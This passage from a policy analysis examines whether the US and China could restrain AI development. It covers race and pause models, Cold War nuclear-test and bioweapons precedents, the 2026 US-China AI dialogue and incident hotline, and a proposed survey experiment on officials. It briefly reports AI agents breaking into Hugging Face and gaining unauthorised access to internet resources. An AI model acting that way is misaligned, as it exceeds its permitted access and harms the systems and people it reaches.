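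Inspection becomes harder as the pause goes on. Both countries keep adding chips, so the time in which a secret programme could catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. Inspectors must find it sooner, which costs more. In Gan's example, inspections become too expensive to continue after about 19 months. Halving their cost extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it prevents any agreement. The time is also shorter when the two countries are closer in computing power, because a follower that relies on its own research doesn't slow down as it catches up.

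In this model, more danger does not always help the two sides hold back. If racing carries the 80 percent risk in the table, a leader that discovers cheating would rather keep waiting than restart the race. The follower knows this, so the threat of a race doesn't deter it from cheating until about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable. At a much lower risk the threat is believable, but avoiding a race is hardly worth the inspections required. The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model don't face the problem of an unbelievable threat at high levels of hazard, because their pacing no longer depends on a threat.

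Gan says he has no evidence to guide the values he assigns to survival and strategic control, and that the other national values are also illustrative. The 19-month figure is therefore not a forecast of how long a real agreement would last, but researchers could ask officials for the values that determine it.

### When the danger is reason enough to stop

The companies in the original race model could never lose more from a disaster than they hoped to win. Roussel and colleagues drop that limit and ask when a country would stop developing superintelligence out of self-interest. Each of two countries either races or pauses, and if a racing country wins, there is a 15 percent chance of catastrophe. A safe win is worth 1, and C is the harm from a catastrophe on the same scale, so C = 2 means a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

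For two evenly matched countries, their formulas give these thresholds:

| | Both race | Either both race or both pause | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The winner takes everything** | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| **The loser keeps 30% of the value** | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |
| **The winner takes everything, but who will win is less certain** | C below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |

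In the middle column, the countries are in an assurance game, and the outcome depends on whether they trust each other to pause. In the last column, each would pause even if the other raced, because a country that pauses alone is no worse off on balance than if it had raced. The thresholds drop considerably when losing the race is less bad or when cutting corners has less effect on who wins.

A large lead produces a fourth situation. If the leader would win about 95 percent of the time when both sides act alike, it pauses regardless of what the follower does, because it gains almost nothing from racing. The follower still races unless C is above about 3.9, since cutting corners is its best chance of winning. American officials fear this outcome, although the model leaves out how much a follower depends on copying the leader.

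Roussel and colleagues argue that a moratorium is becoming more plausible because people increasingly believe that losing control of AI would be very damaging. They cite expert warnings, opinion polls, and the AI safety summits and institutes that governments have set up since 2023. This is fairly weak evidence about the thresholds. A government can set up an institute without believing that a catastrophe would be several times worse than losing to China, and its fear of losing may have grown as well. Bessent's warnings about a Chinese victory suggest that at least one senior official thinks losing would be very damaging. Two members of the team also work with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence, and the paper has not yet been peer-reviewed.

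*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) starts from the racers' own beliefs. According to Roussel and colleagues, it argues that a race makes both a great-power war and a loss of control more likely, so rational countries should seek mutual restraint. Part of the reasoning is presumably that people want to win the race because they think superintelligence would give its owner decisive power, and the same belief gives a rival a strong reason to attack before the leader finishes.

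Whether that makes racing unwise depends on whether the prize or the shared danger grows faster. Abraham and colleagues treat the two as independent, and they list a link between them among the changes that could alter their results. An official could believe in decisive power but expect nuclear weapons to deter any attack. The danger of war would then add little, and racing might still look better. So the argument doesn't prove that mutual restraint is the only rational choice, but it does show that an official who cites decisive power as a reason to race should also say how she expects China to react to the prospect of losing.

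### Beliefs that a survey could measure

Some inputs to these models are physical facts, such as how quickly computing power grows. Most of the inputs that determine whether the result is racing or restraint are judgments about the future, and researchers could survey decision-makers about them.

| Belief | Where it appears in the models | Which answer favours restraint |
|---|---|---|
| **How much holding back alone lowers the chance of leading** | 0.5 − x for Abraham and colleagues; κ for Gan | A small drop |
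| **How bad it would be to come second** | A − B for Abraham and colleagues; the prize for Gan | Not much worse than winning |
| **How much the rival's progress hurts** | β for Fudenberg and Koh | Depends on whether the rival is expected to pace |
| **How likely a catastrophe is at full speed** | The hazard in every model | Usually a high chance |
| **How much each month of delay reduces that chance** | Gan's value of a month; linked to g for Fudenberg and Koh | A large reduction |
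| **How bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing** | C for Roussel and colleagues | Much worse |
| **How soon AGI could arrive** | The chance per round for Abraham and colleagues | Not within the time it takes to catch a cheat |
| **How long a rival could advance in secret** | The release lag for Fudenberg and Koh; the time inspectors have for Gan | A short time |
| **What the rival would do if one's own side slowed down** | The rival's best response in every model | It would slow down too |

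The first two beliefs determine the part of the perceived cost that depends on the rival, and the last three matter most for conditional restraint.

The last belief in the table also involves guessing what the other side thinks. An American official may consider catastrophe far worse than losing and still expect China to race, because she assumes Chinese leaders see less danger than she does. Asking her what she believes and what she thinks her Chinese counterpart believes would show whether she objects to restraint because of her own view of the danger or because of the view she attributes to Beijing.

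## Rivals that accepted limits: nuclear tests, biological weapons and the US–China talks of 2026

In some of the models, rivals hold back because each can see what the other does and respond in time. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union had to choose whether to hold back, and they reached agreements on nuclear tests and biological weapons. These agreements are the best-known historical support for the counterargument that competition can push rivals to coordinate.

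The two cases show what officials expected to lose by restraint and what the other side did. They cannot show how often attempts to set limits between rivals succeed, because they were chosen for being famous. Estimating that would require a list of every occasion on which one rival proposed a limit to another, including the forgotten failures.

| American decision | Kind of restraint | Could the Soviet Union cheat unseen? | What it did |
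|---|---|---|---|
| **Test moratorium, 1958** | Conditional | It could prepare tests in secret, and perhaps hold small ones underground | Stopped for almost three years, then resumed |
| **Halt to atmospheric tests, June 1963** | Conditional | Not for long | Held no atmospheric tests and signed a treaty in August |
| **Renunciation of biological weapons, 1969** | Unilateral | Yes | Kept its programme |
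| **Biological Weapons Convention, 1972** | Mutual, without inspections | Yes | Signed, then secretly expanded its programme |

### Nuclear tests

In March 1958 the Soviet Union, which had just finished a series of nuclear tests, announced that it would stop testing. The US was about to start its own series and went ahead with it. President Eisenhower then offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when negotiations were due to open, if the Soviet Union did the same. After two more Soviet tests in early November, both countries stopped.

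Eisenhower's advisers disagreed about how much a halt to nuclear testing would hurt the United States. The Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department wanted to keep testing new warheads. But the State Department's published records, *Foreign Relations of the United States*, show that his science adviser, James Killian, expected a halt to preserve an American technical advantage that would otherwise disappear within a few years. A country that is ahead can gain from a halt, provided the halt actually binds its rival.

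The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov thought a halt would help *his* side. In July 1961 he passed the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a note warning that new tests would only favour the US, as he recalls in his *Memoirs* (1990). He and Killian were probably not both right, but an agreement is easier to reach if each side believes it gains from stopping.

Khrushchev rejected the advice. He was confronting the West over Berlin, and the Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, less than three weeks after East Germany began building the Berlin Wall. It carried out dozens of tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. It must have prepared the tests while it was still negotiating.

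The Americans had also been debating whether to resume testing. That summer a panel led by the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky told President Kennedy that no proposed test was urgent enough to make a reasonable delay critical, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to resume soon. The US held an underground test two weeks after the first Soviet test, but it wasn't ready to test in the atmosphere in earnest until April 1962. Kennedy had said in March that the US would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

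Fifteen months later Kennedy came close to doing so. In a speech at American University on 10 June 1963, he promised that the US would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't either. This was a safer promise than Eisenhower's because fallout drifts across borders, so American instruments could detect a Soviet atmospheric test without inspectors on Soviet soil. Kennedy was also giving up little at that moment, because both countries had finished large series of atmospheric tests in late 1962.

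On 2 July Khrushchev said he would accept a ban that left out underground tests, and negotiators in Moscow agreed on a text by 25 July. In *The Kennedy Experiment*, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni (1967) treated Kennedy's speech as the start of a series of reciprocal gestures. The timing fits, but Kennedy had announced in the same speech that Khrushchev had already agreed to the Moscow talks, so Kennedy's promise can't have caused them, though it may have improved the atmosphere.

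The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests largely because the two sides couldn't agree on how many inspections would be enough to tell small tests from earthquakes. Both kept testing underground for decades, and each held more tests after the treaty than before it.

Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued to the Senate that the treaty would slow Soviet progress and prolong American superiority, since the US had more experience of testing underground. The Joint Chiefs accepted it on condition that the US kept up a vigorous underground testing programme, maintained its weapons laboratories and stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests. They evidently still saw a disadvantage in restraint, but thought these safeguards made it tolerable.

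Fear of a shared danger seems to best explain why both leaders wanted a treaty in 1963. They had come close to nuclear war over Cuba the previous October, and the public worried about radioactive fallout in milk. The leaders could agree on this limit and not a broader one because moving tests underground required little sacrifice.

The US–Soviet contest over Berlin helped to end the nuclear testing moratorium in 1961, but the contest over Cuba helped to produce the test ban treaty in 1963. Kennedy also instructed his negotiator, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would help to stop China from getting nuclear weapons. Competition with one rival can therefore be a reason to cooperate with another, which is different from two rivals cooperating because they compete with each other.

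### Biological weapons

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 without asking for anything in return. He limited American research to defensive work, such as vaccines, and ordered the stockpile destroyed. The US had finished destroying it by 1973.

Jonathan Tucker (2002) reconstructed Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons from declassified documents in *A Farewell to Germs*. Some military officials wanted to keep the ability to retaliate in kind, but Nixon thought that nuclear weapons already deterred a biological attack. Germs also made poor weapons for a superpower because they act slowly, depend on the weather and can spread to the attacker's own side. Nixon's advisers worried that American work would encourage smaller countries to develop a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Nixon also had political reasons, because the US had drawn heavy criticism for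 using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

The low military value of biological weapons best explains Nixon's decision to give them up. Under the perceived-cost formula, he could think the Soviet Union quite likely to pull ahead in these weapons and still see little cost, because he thought the loss would be small. He also feared that the weapons would spread. Competition with the Soviet Union hardly explains the decision, except that it had led the United States to build a nuclear arsenal that made biological weapons unnecessary.

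In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but provides for no inspections. Soon afterwards the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that worked secretly on weapons. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe a programme that employed tens of thousands of people and lasted until the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, finally admitted in 1992 that the military had been responsible.

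Nixon's decision didn't reassure Soviet weapons scientists. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were merely hiding their programme better. They may have had some grounds for that. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2000) that US intelligence had used double agents to feed Moscow false hints of a continuing secret programme. If so, US intelligence was undermining the signal sent by Nixon's decision.

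The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale, yet there is little sign that the US was worse off for having renounced biological weapons in 1969. An American stockpile would probably not have stopped the Soviet programme, and nuclear deterrence remained in place. The renunciation is therefore an example of unilateral restraint that did little harm, but it is a poor guide to AI, which American and Chinese leaders both regard as one of the most valuable technologies there is. AI does resemble biology more than nuclear testing in that violations are hard to spot. A data centre that trains a forbidden model looks much like one that serves customers, just as a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant.

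### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to launch an official AI dialogue at their May 2026 summit in Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, an AFP report published by TAG24. Xi and President Biden had already agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and officials from both countries met in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year the two leaders agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but AFP reports that little further cooperation followed.

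Xi's visit to Washington in September produced two specific results, a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* gives the Chinese foreign ministry's account, and InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) gives the White House's. The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

| | American account | Chinese account |
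|---|---|---|
| **Dialogue, September** | On risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November | On risks and benefits, with the next round in November |
| **Incident channel, September** | To help de-escalate serious incidents | For AI-related incidents |
| **Name of the technology** | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |
| **Shenzhen, November** | "Joint guardrails", and humans involved in military decisions | Coordination against safety risks, with AI always under human control |

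The two accounts of September differ mainly over the name, and both leave the hard questions unanswered. InfoCom notes that the White House gave no date for opening the channel and did not define which incidents would justify its use or what information each side would share.

Paul Triolo, a China specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, expects one trigger for using the channel to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Before that could work, he said, each government would need a domestic system that requires its companies to report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks the two governments would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

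On 10 November, Bessent added that the US expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing test methods could make both countries' models safer, but it doesn't oblige either country to run a test or hold back a model that fails. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.

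The promises made in Shenzhen were broader and even less detailed. Trump told reporters afterwards that AI "may be too super" and that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody announced what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. The Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism either, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

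The understanding on military AI comes closest to a limit. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), from Reuters). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this understanding in any written statement released after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the two governments would still have to define a major action and decide how much human involvement is enough. Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance.

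Even if both countries kept to the understanding, it would limit how they use AI in war but not what they build. In September, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's AI and drone capabilities, according to the Epoch Times article *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). Such a command could keep growing as long as a person approved each major operation. Nothing the two countries have announced limits the training, capability or release of any model.

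### Competition, incidents or trade

The leaders agreed to a dialogue in May, and OpenAI's agents didn't break into Hugging Face until July, so this summer's incidents can't have started the talks. But fear of AI was already a motive. Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability, and Bessent's concern in May about non-state actors fits that worry.

The incidents may still have shaped what the two sides agreed in September. In May, Bessent spoke of a protocol, but by September, in preparatory meetings with Chinese officials, he was focusing on a channel for incidents. When VOA asked experts what might trigger an alert, they described events similar to those of the summer. A week and a half before the summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributed AI's place at the top of the agenda to concern about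 catastrophic risks to humanity. This doesn't prove that the incidents led to the channel, since rivals often agree to hotlines at summits. If minutes or drafts from before July already include the channel, the incidents probably added urgency rather than the idea.

Competition is part of the background to the 2026 talks, but other explanations fit their timing at least as well. Bessent explained the talks in May by saying that the world's "two AI superpowers" were going to start talking, and the two countries would need each other's cooperation less if they were not building such powerful systems. But competition was already intense when officials met in Geneva in 2024, and little came of that meeting. Showing that competition caused the 2026 talks would require evidence that the two sides became more willing to negotiate as the race tightened.

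One of these is trade. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a report from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, places the September exchanges within consultations on economic and trade issues. The summit also produced tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. The two governments were trying to steady their relations, and AI may have been one more subject on which they could announce progress. If that is the main reason for the talks, they could lapse when the trade truce does, regardless of the danger from AI.

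Trump's position changed considerably in two months. On 24 September he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). On 20 November he announced joint guardrails. Between those dates, OpenAI twice disclosed serious problems with its models, a growing number of technology outages led Trump to replace the White House's cyber director, and his party did badly in the midterm elections. Any of these could have influenced him, as could a wish to return from Shenzhen with an achievement.

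Frudd reports that after the summit Trump told Fox News he was open to reasonable regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". That objection concerns the domestic cost of restraint, which an agreement with Beijing would not remove. Around the same time he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", so the fear of losing remained.

### Making restraint believable

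If either government did decide to hold back, it would have to convince the other. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines a related problem, in which the US is about to get AI so powerful that it could threaten other countries' survival, and a rival considers attacking first to prevent this. The paper defines restraint as a commitment not to use such power to threaten a rival's survival. A country could keep that commitment without slowing its AI development at all, but much of the paper's analysis of promises also applies to a pause.

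They sort costly signals by when a government pays for them.

| Signal | When the government pays | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge to respect other countries' sovereignty | A dominant country may no longer care about its reputation |
| **Sunk cost** | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI systems follow such a pledge | A government that plans to cheat would pay too |
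| **Instalment cost** | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on the same research | The same |
| **Reducible cost** | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | Assets that a third party holds | The sum may be too small, or the government may take it back by force |

A penalty for cheating works better than a sacrifice made in advance because the government bears the penalty only if it cheats. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 50 by using its AI to dominate a rival. If it has already given up 20 as a gesture of goodwill, it ends up with 30 if it attacks and −20 if it doesn't, so attacking is still better by 50. If it loses 20 only when it attacks, it gets 30 from attacking and 0 from keeping its word. Attacking is then better by only 30, but the penalty is still too small to prevent it. In the simplest version of Patell and Guest's model, the promise holds only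 if the penalty is at least as large as the gain, here 50.

Even then, an aggressive government would make the same promise as a peaceful one, because both want to avoid being attacked. The rival learns that cheating wouldn't be worthwhile, but still can't tell whether the government has good intentions.

The Cold War cases fit this pattern fairly well, although neither involved such overwhelming power. Destroying the biological stockpile was mostly a sunk cost, and Soviet officials dismissed it. Everyone could foresee the penalty for breaking Kennedy's promise not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. The Soviet Union would detect the breach and could resume its own tests.

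Two problems make such promises harder to believe when AI is involved. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power shift, is that a penalty that looks large today may look trivial to a country that AI has made far richer and stronger. The second, the type shift, is that a government's aims can change after it makes a promise, because new people take office or because power changes the people already there. Trump rejected guardrails in September and announced them in November, and he has only two years left in office, so Chinese officials have reason to wonder how long the new position will last.

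One of the more concrete proposals is to place AI chips in escrow. The US would house a large number of its chips in a country that it doesn't control, use them remotely, and lose them if it broke its commitment. The same arrangement could support a pause, since the host could switch the chips off if the US resumed forbidden training. However, the US would be exposing some of its most valuable assets to seizure, and a future American government might be able to take them back by force. The proposal also conflicts with current policy, as Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad.

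Verification is also difficult and risky. A rival would need to know that the AI systems it can see are what the US says they are, and that there are no others. Patell and Guest think checking the second claim might require tracking large amounts of computing power across the country to rule out secret data centres. The second claim matters more for a pause, because a single hidden training run could defeat its purpose. Inspectors checking the first claim could also learn how to build better models, so the leading country would risk part of its lead to prove its restraint.

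However, a rival doesn't need complete certainty. Patell and Guest argue that real adversaries would be unsure whether AI can give anyone such an advantage, whether the US will get it and whether the US would abuse it. Several weak measures together could then be enough to keep a rival from attacking. A pause requires more certainty, because a rival that stops its own development has to trust the other side's promise for as long as the pause lasts.

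Diplomacy on its own is the weakest signal, because a government gives up nothing by offering private assurances. Patell and Guest still consider regular meetings useful because they let each government notice if the other's aims are changing, and they create the contacts through which the two could negotiate commitments that demand more of them. The US–China dialogue has given the two governments a place to make commitments, but they haven't yet made any that they would lose much by breaking.

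### Talks that leave the race as it was

Sceptics can accept everything the two governments have announced and still doubt that it amounts to coordination, because rivals often talk in order to compete more safely. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

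The warmth in Shenzhen may have been part of the competition. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero argues that Beijing needs a good relationship with Trump to stop a spiral of further export controls. If she is right, China has a reason to agree to AI talks even if it sees little danger in AI, because friendlier relations could help it get the chips it needs to catch up.

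Bessent has said openly that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. He said that the US "must stay ahead" and that American companies at the frontier were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of September may already be close to the most the relationship allows. At a panel reported on by VOA, he said that China is close enough to the US to believe it can catch up, and that this makes any cooperation harder.

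An incident channel could even make racing more attractive. In the simplest race model, a large shared danger gives both sides a reason to hold back. If a hotline makes it less likely that a runaway AI agent leads to war, both countries become safer at any given speed, but each also has slightly less reason to slow down. A successful hotline therefore wouldn't be evidence of restraint. It would still be worth having, because avoiding a war matters more than keeping a reason to negotiate.

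The history of nuclear weapons allows a more hopeful reading. The US and the Soviet Union agreed on their own hotline on 20 June 1963, ten days after Kennedy's speech and about six weeks before they signed the test ban. McGuire also thinks that dialogue can build confidence and help both governments understand the risks. But the hotline didn't produce the treaty. The two countries had been negotiating it on and off since 1958, and had argued for years about specific limits and how to check them. Washington and Beijing have not yet said which limits on AI development they would be willing to discuss. Their next chance is in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

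## A study that would measure the effect among decision-makers

American officials' statements about China can't show what they would have said if Chinese models were further behind, but an experiment could come closer. Researchers would give officials, congressional staff, military officers and managers at AI companies the same proposal to delay new models, randomly vary what each person reads about China, and compare the answers. Lundgren and Tallberg's results for well-paid managers and professionals suggest that polls of voters are a doubtful substitute.

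### One rule, three facts about China

In the proposal, every leading American developer has to wait before releasing its most capable new model, while government testers check whether it could help someone carry out a major cyberattack. Companies can go on developing other models in the meantime, and China promises nothing in return. Everyone reads this text, followed by three facts that vary:

| Fact | Less worrying version | More worrying version |
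|---|---|---|
| **Capability gap** | The best Chinese models are nine months behind | They are three months behind |
| **China's expected response** | Chinese developers will probably delay their own releases too | They will probably use the time to catch up |
| **Verification** | The US would know within weeks what they had done | The US might not know for a year |

The scenario takes place in 2028 because officials who know the current estimates of the gap might not believe a different figure for today. Most of those estimates are between three and nine months, so both versions of the gap are plausible. A group that read nothing about China would be a poor low-rivalry comparison because its members would rely on their own beliefs about China.

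A computer chooses each fact independently, so half the people who read about a three-month gap also read that China will probably slow down. In the news, a rival described as close tends also to be described as hostile. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) used this method in *Too brutal for war* to separate the effect of the type of weapon used in a military strike from the effects of the strike's expected casualties and effectiveness. The 1,046 American adults in their experiment cared most about casualties, but they often preferred a strike with a more acceptable weapon even when it was less effective or killed more people. If the deadliest strikes had always involved nuclear weapons, the experiment could not have shown that people also cared about the type of weapon.

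Managers at AI companies could then read a second scenario in which only their own company has to wait, and its nearest competitor is either Chinese or American. Comparing responses to the two versions would separate the effect of competition with China from the effect of competition at home.

### Four questions

Participants first state the longest delay they would accept, from 0 to 365 days. This question comes before the ones about China so that those don't influence the answer.

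Participants then estimate the chance that a Chinese company will have the world's best model at the end of 2029, once assuming no delay and once assuming a 90-day delay. The difference between the two estimates is the rise in probability used to calculate the perceived cost. Everyone has to judge the same 90-day delay, because someone who would accept only ten days might otherwise estimate the effect of a ten-day delay.

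Next, they rate how bad a Chinese lead would be for the US, from 0 for no harm to 100 for a loss as bad as defeat in a major war. Researchers should multiply each person's rise in probability by their loss rating before averaging. If half the officials expect a rise of 10 percentage points and a loss of 100, and the other half expect no rise and no loss, the average increase in expected loss is 5. Multiplying the two averages would give only 2.5.

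The last question measures support for conditional restraint, an agreement under which both countries delay their releases by the same number of days. The answers would show whether officials who refuse to wait alone would wait if China did too.

### An invented result

Suppose people who read about a nine-month gap would accept 80 days on average, and people who read about a three-month gap would accept 50. Random assignment gives both groups a similar mix of the other two facts, so those facts shouldn't explain the difference.

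We can convert the 30 days into a change in perceived cost if we assume, as in the earlier invented example about Trump's order, that a review has a safety benefit of 10 points whatever its length. An official who believed this would accept up to 80 days if each day cost 0.125 points, and up to 50 days if each cost 0.2 points. The smaller gap would then have raised the perceived cost of a day by 60 percent. The figure would be different if she thought that longer tests caught more dangers.

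An average also doesn't show how many people would accept a particular rule. If the answers roughly followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 60 days, the share willing to accept 90 days, the limit in Trump's May draft, would fall from 43 to 25 percent. The share willing to accept the 30 days in the signed order would fall from 80 to 63 percent, still a majority. Real answers can't follow a bell curve exactly, because nobody can accept fewer than zero days, so researchers should count how many respondents would accept each limit.

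### How many people the study needs

The number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers vary around their average, and δ is the effect the researchers want to detect. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent when there is no effect. The 0.84 gives the study 80 percent *power*, meaning an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result if the true effect is δ.

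With a standard deviation of 60 days and an effect of 30 days, n is 2 × 7.84 × 3,600 / 900, or about 63 people per group. Detecting an effect a third as large, 10 days, takes nine times as many people, about 565 per group. The table uses the same formula to calculate the detectable effect from the group size.

| People in each group | Smallest effect the study has an 80% chance of detecting |
|---|---|
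| **25** | 48 days |
| **50** | 34 days |
| **63** | 30 days |
| **200** | 17 days |
| **565** | 10 days |

A small sample of senior people is therefore suitable only for finding a large effect, and it can exaggerate a smaller one. With 25 people per group, a difference has to exceed 33 days to be statistically significant, so if the true effect were 10 days, any significant result in the right direction would be more than three times that size.

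The standard deviation of 60 days is a guess that a pilot study would have to check. If it were 90 days, detecting a 30-day effect would take about 142 people per group. Without the upper limit of 365 days on answers, a single participant in a group of 63 who answered "ten years" instead of 50 days would raise the group's average by 57 days, more than enough to hide the effect.

The study can test all three facts on the same 126 people, because each comparison splits them in a different way. Testing whether one fact changes the effect of another takes a larger sample. For example, researchers would need about 500 people to detect whether the gap's effect is 30 days smaller when the US can verify what China does than when it can't. Separate estimates for officials, staff, officers and managers would also take about 500 people, with 126 in each profession.

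Researchers would need considerably fewer people if they asked each person about several scenarios. If people's answers to two scenarios had a correlation of 0.7, about 20 people would be enough to detect a 30-day effect, and about 170 to detect a 10-day effect. But people could see what had changed between the questions, as they could in the Brookings poll on AI in warfare. Researchers could compare groups using only each person's first answer, then check whether the later answers give a similar result.

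### Whom researchers could recruit

Military colleges have provided some of the largest samples. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, recruited 1,894 officers and civilian officials through four such colleges in North America and Europe. The colleges included his survey in their courses in return for feedback to each participant, and in most year groups more than 90 percent of students took part. A study with a sample of that size could detect an effect of well under 10 days. However, the colonels and diplomats who take these courses don't decide when an AI company may release a model.

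*Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) used answers from 4,852 members of the foreign policy elite, collected in seven surveys between 2004 and 2024. The average was nearly 700 per survey, but such samples include academics, journalists and think tank staff as well as decision-makers. Researchers can also recruit elected officials, as the political scientist Bram has done in experiments with local politicians and state legislators.

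Low response rates are a bigger obstacle with busy legislators and their staff. If one in ten replied, about the rate in some surveys of state legislators, researchers would have to send 1,260 invitations to recruit 126 participants. To recruit the 1,130 needed to detect a 10-day effect, they would have to send 11,300 invitations, far more than there are congressional staff who work on AI. Those who did reply might also care more about AI than their colleagues.

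A large sample of the public could help with planning the study. Guntermann and Lenz's *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* describes a review of experiments run on both political elites and ordinary people. The elites included current and former politicians, civil servants and military officers. After a correction for the number of tests, the two groups responded significantly differently in only 19 of 162 comparisons. But many real differences would go undetected in small elite samples, so an effect among voters is only a reasonable first guess at the effect among officials.

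*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an experiment that came close to this question. In October 2023, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges each read nine descriptions of an AI system in a large war. The descriptions varied in nine ways, including the system's precision, the civilian deaths it caused, and which other country had adopted it. The officers' trust in the system was similar whether that country was China, Russia, or an American ally or partner.

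This is only weak evidence that rivalry doesn't matter to the officers. Every scenario involved a war against a "peer adversary", so rivalry was always high. Lushenko also measured trust, and an officer could distrust a system but still want the US to have it because China does. One participant saw Chinese adoption as a reason to be less confident, since China might also have developed countermeasures.

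### When a closer rival makes AI seem more dangerous

The delay participants will accept depends on how dangerous they think AI is as well as on the cost of waiting. Random assignment balances beliefs about danger across the groups before anyone reads the text about China, but the text can change those beliefs.

Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call two versions of a scenario *information equivalent* if the only relevant belief that differs between them is the one researchers want to study. To test for this, they asked 3,080 Americans about a country developing nuclear weapons, which they described at random as a democracy or not. People who read that it was a democracy also thought it more likely to be rich, mostly Christian and an American ally. Any of those beliefs could make them less willing to attack it.

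An official who reads that China is only three months behind may also conclude that AI is advancing faster everywhere, that Chinese spies have stolen American models, or that relations with Beijing are worse. If she decides that AI is more dangerous, she may want longer tests, which could hide part of the effect of rivalry. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw more risk in AI preferred safety over innovation more strongly. But if she mainly fears attacks with Chinese AI, she may want American models sooner for defence, and the effect of losing the lead would look too large.

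To detect the problem, Dafoe and colleagues recommend placebo tests, which are questions about beliefs that should be the same in both groups. Researchers could ask how likely the new American model is to cause a major accident if its developer releases it without delay. If the two groups give different answers, concern about the lead can't account for all 30 days. But a placebo test can only reveal problems researchers thought to ask about, and it could miss even those if the sample is small.

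One remedy is to state how large the danger is, for instance that testers give this model a 2 percent chance of enabling a major cyberattack in either case. In the democracy experiment, adding details about trade, alliances and military strength reduced differences in beliefs about those subjects, but not about religion or oil. Telling people that the scenario was general and not about a real country hardly helped. Too many details can also make a scenario implausible.

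A better remedy is to write a scenario in which chance determines the fact being varied. Dafoe and colleagues wrote another version of their scenario in which an officer shot the president of a fragile democracy. The president either survived, and the country stayed democratic, or died, and the army took over. This version reduced the differences in other beliefs the most, because chance had determined the type of government. In another experiment, about a dispute between China and the US, an accidental collision between two planes changed beliefs about Chinese intentions less than a deliberate attack on an American plane did.

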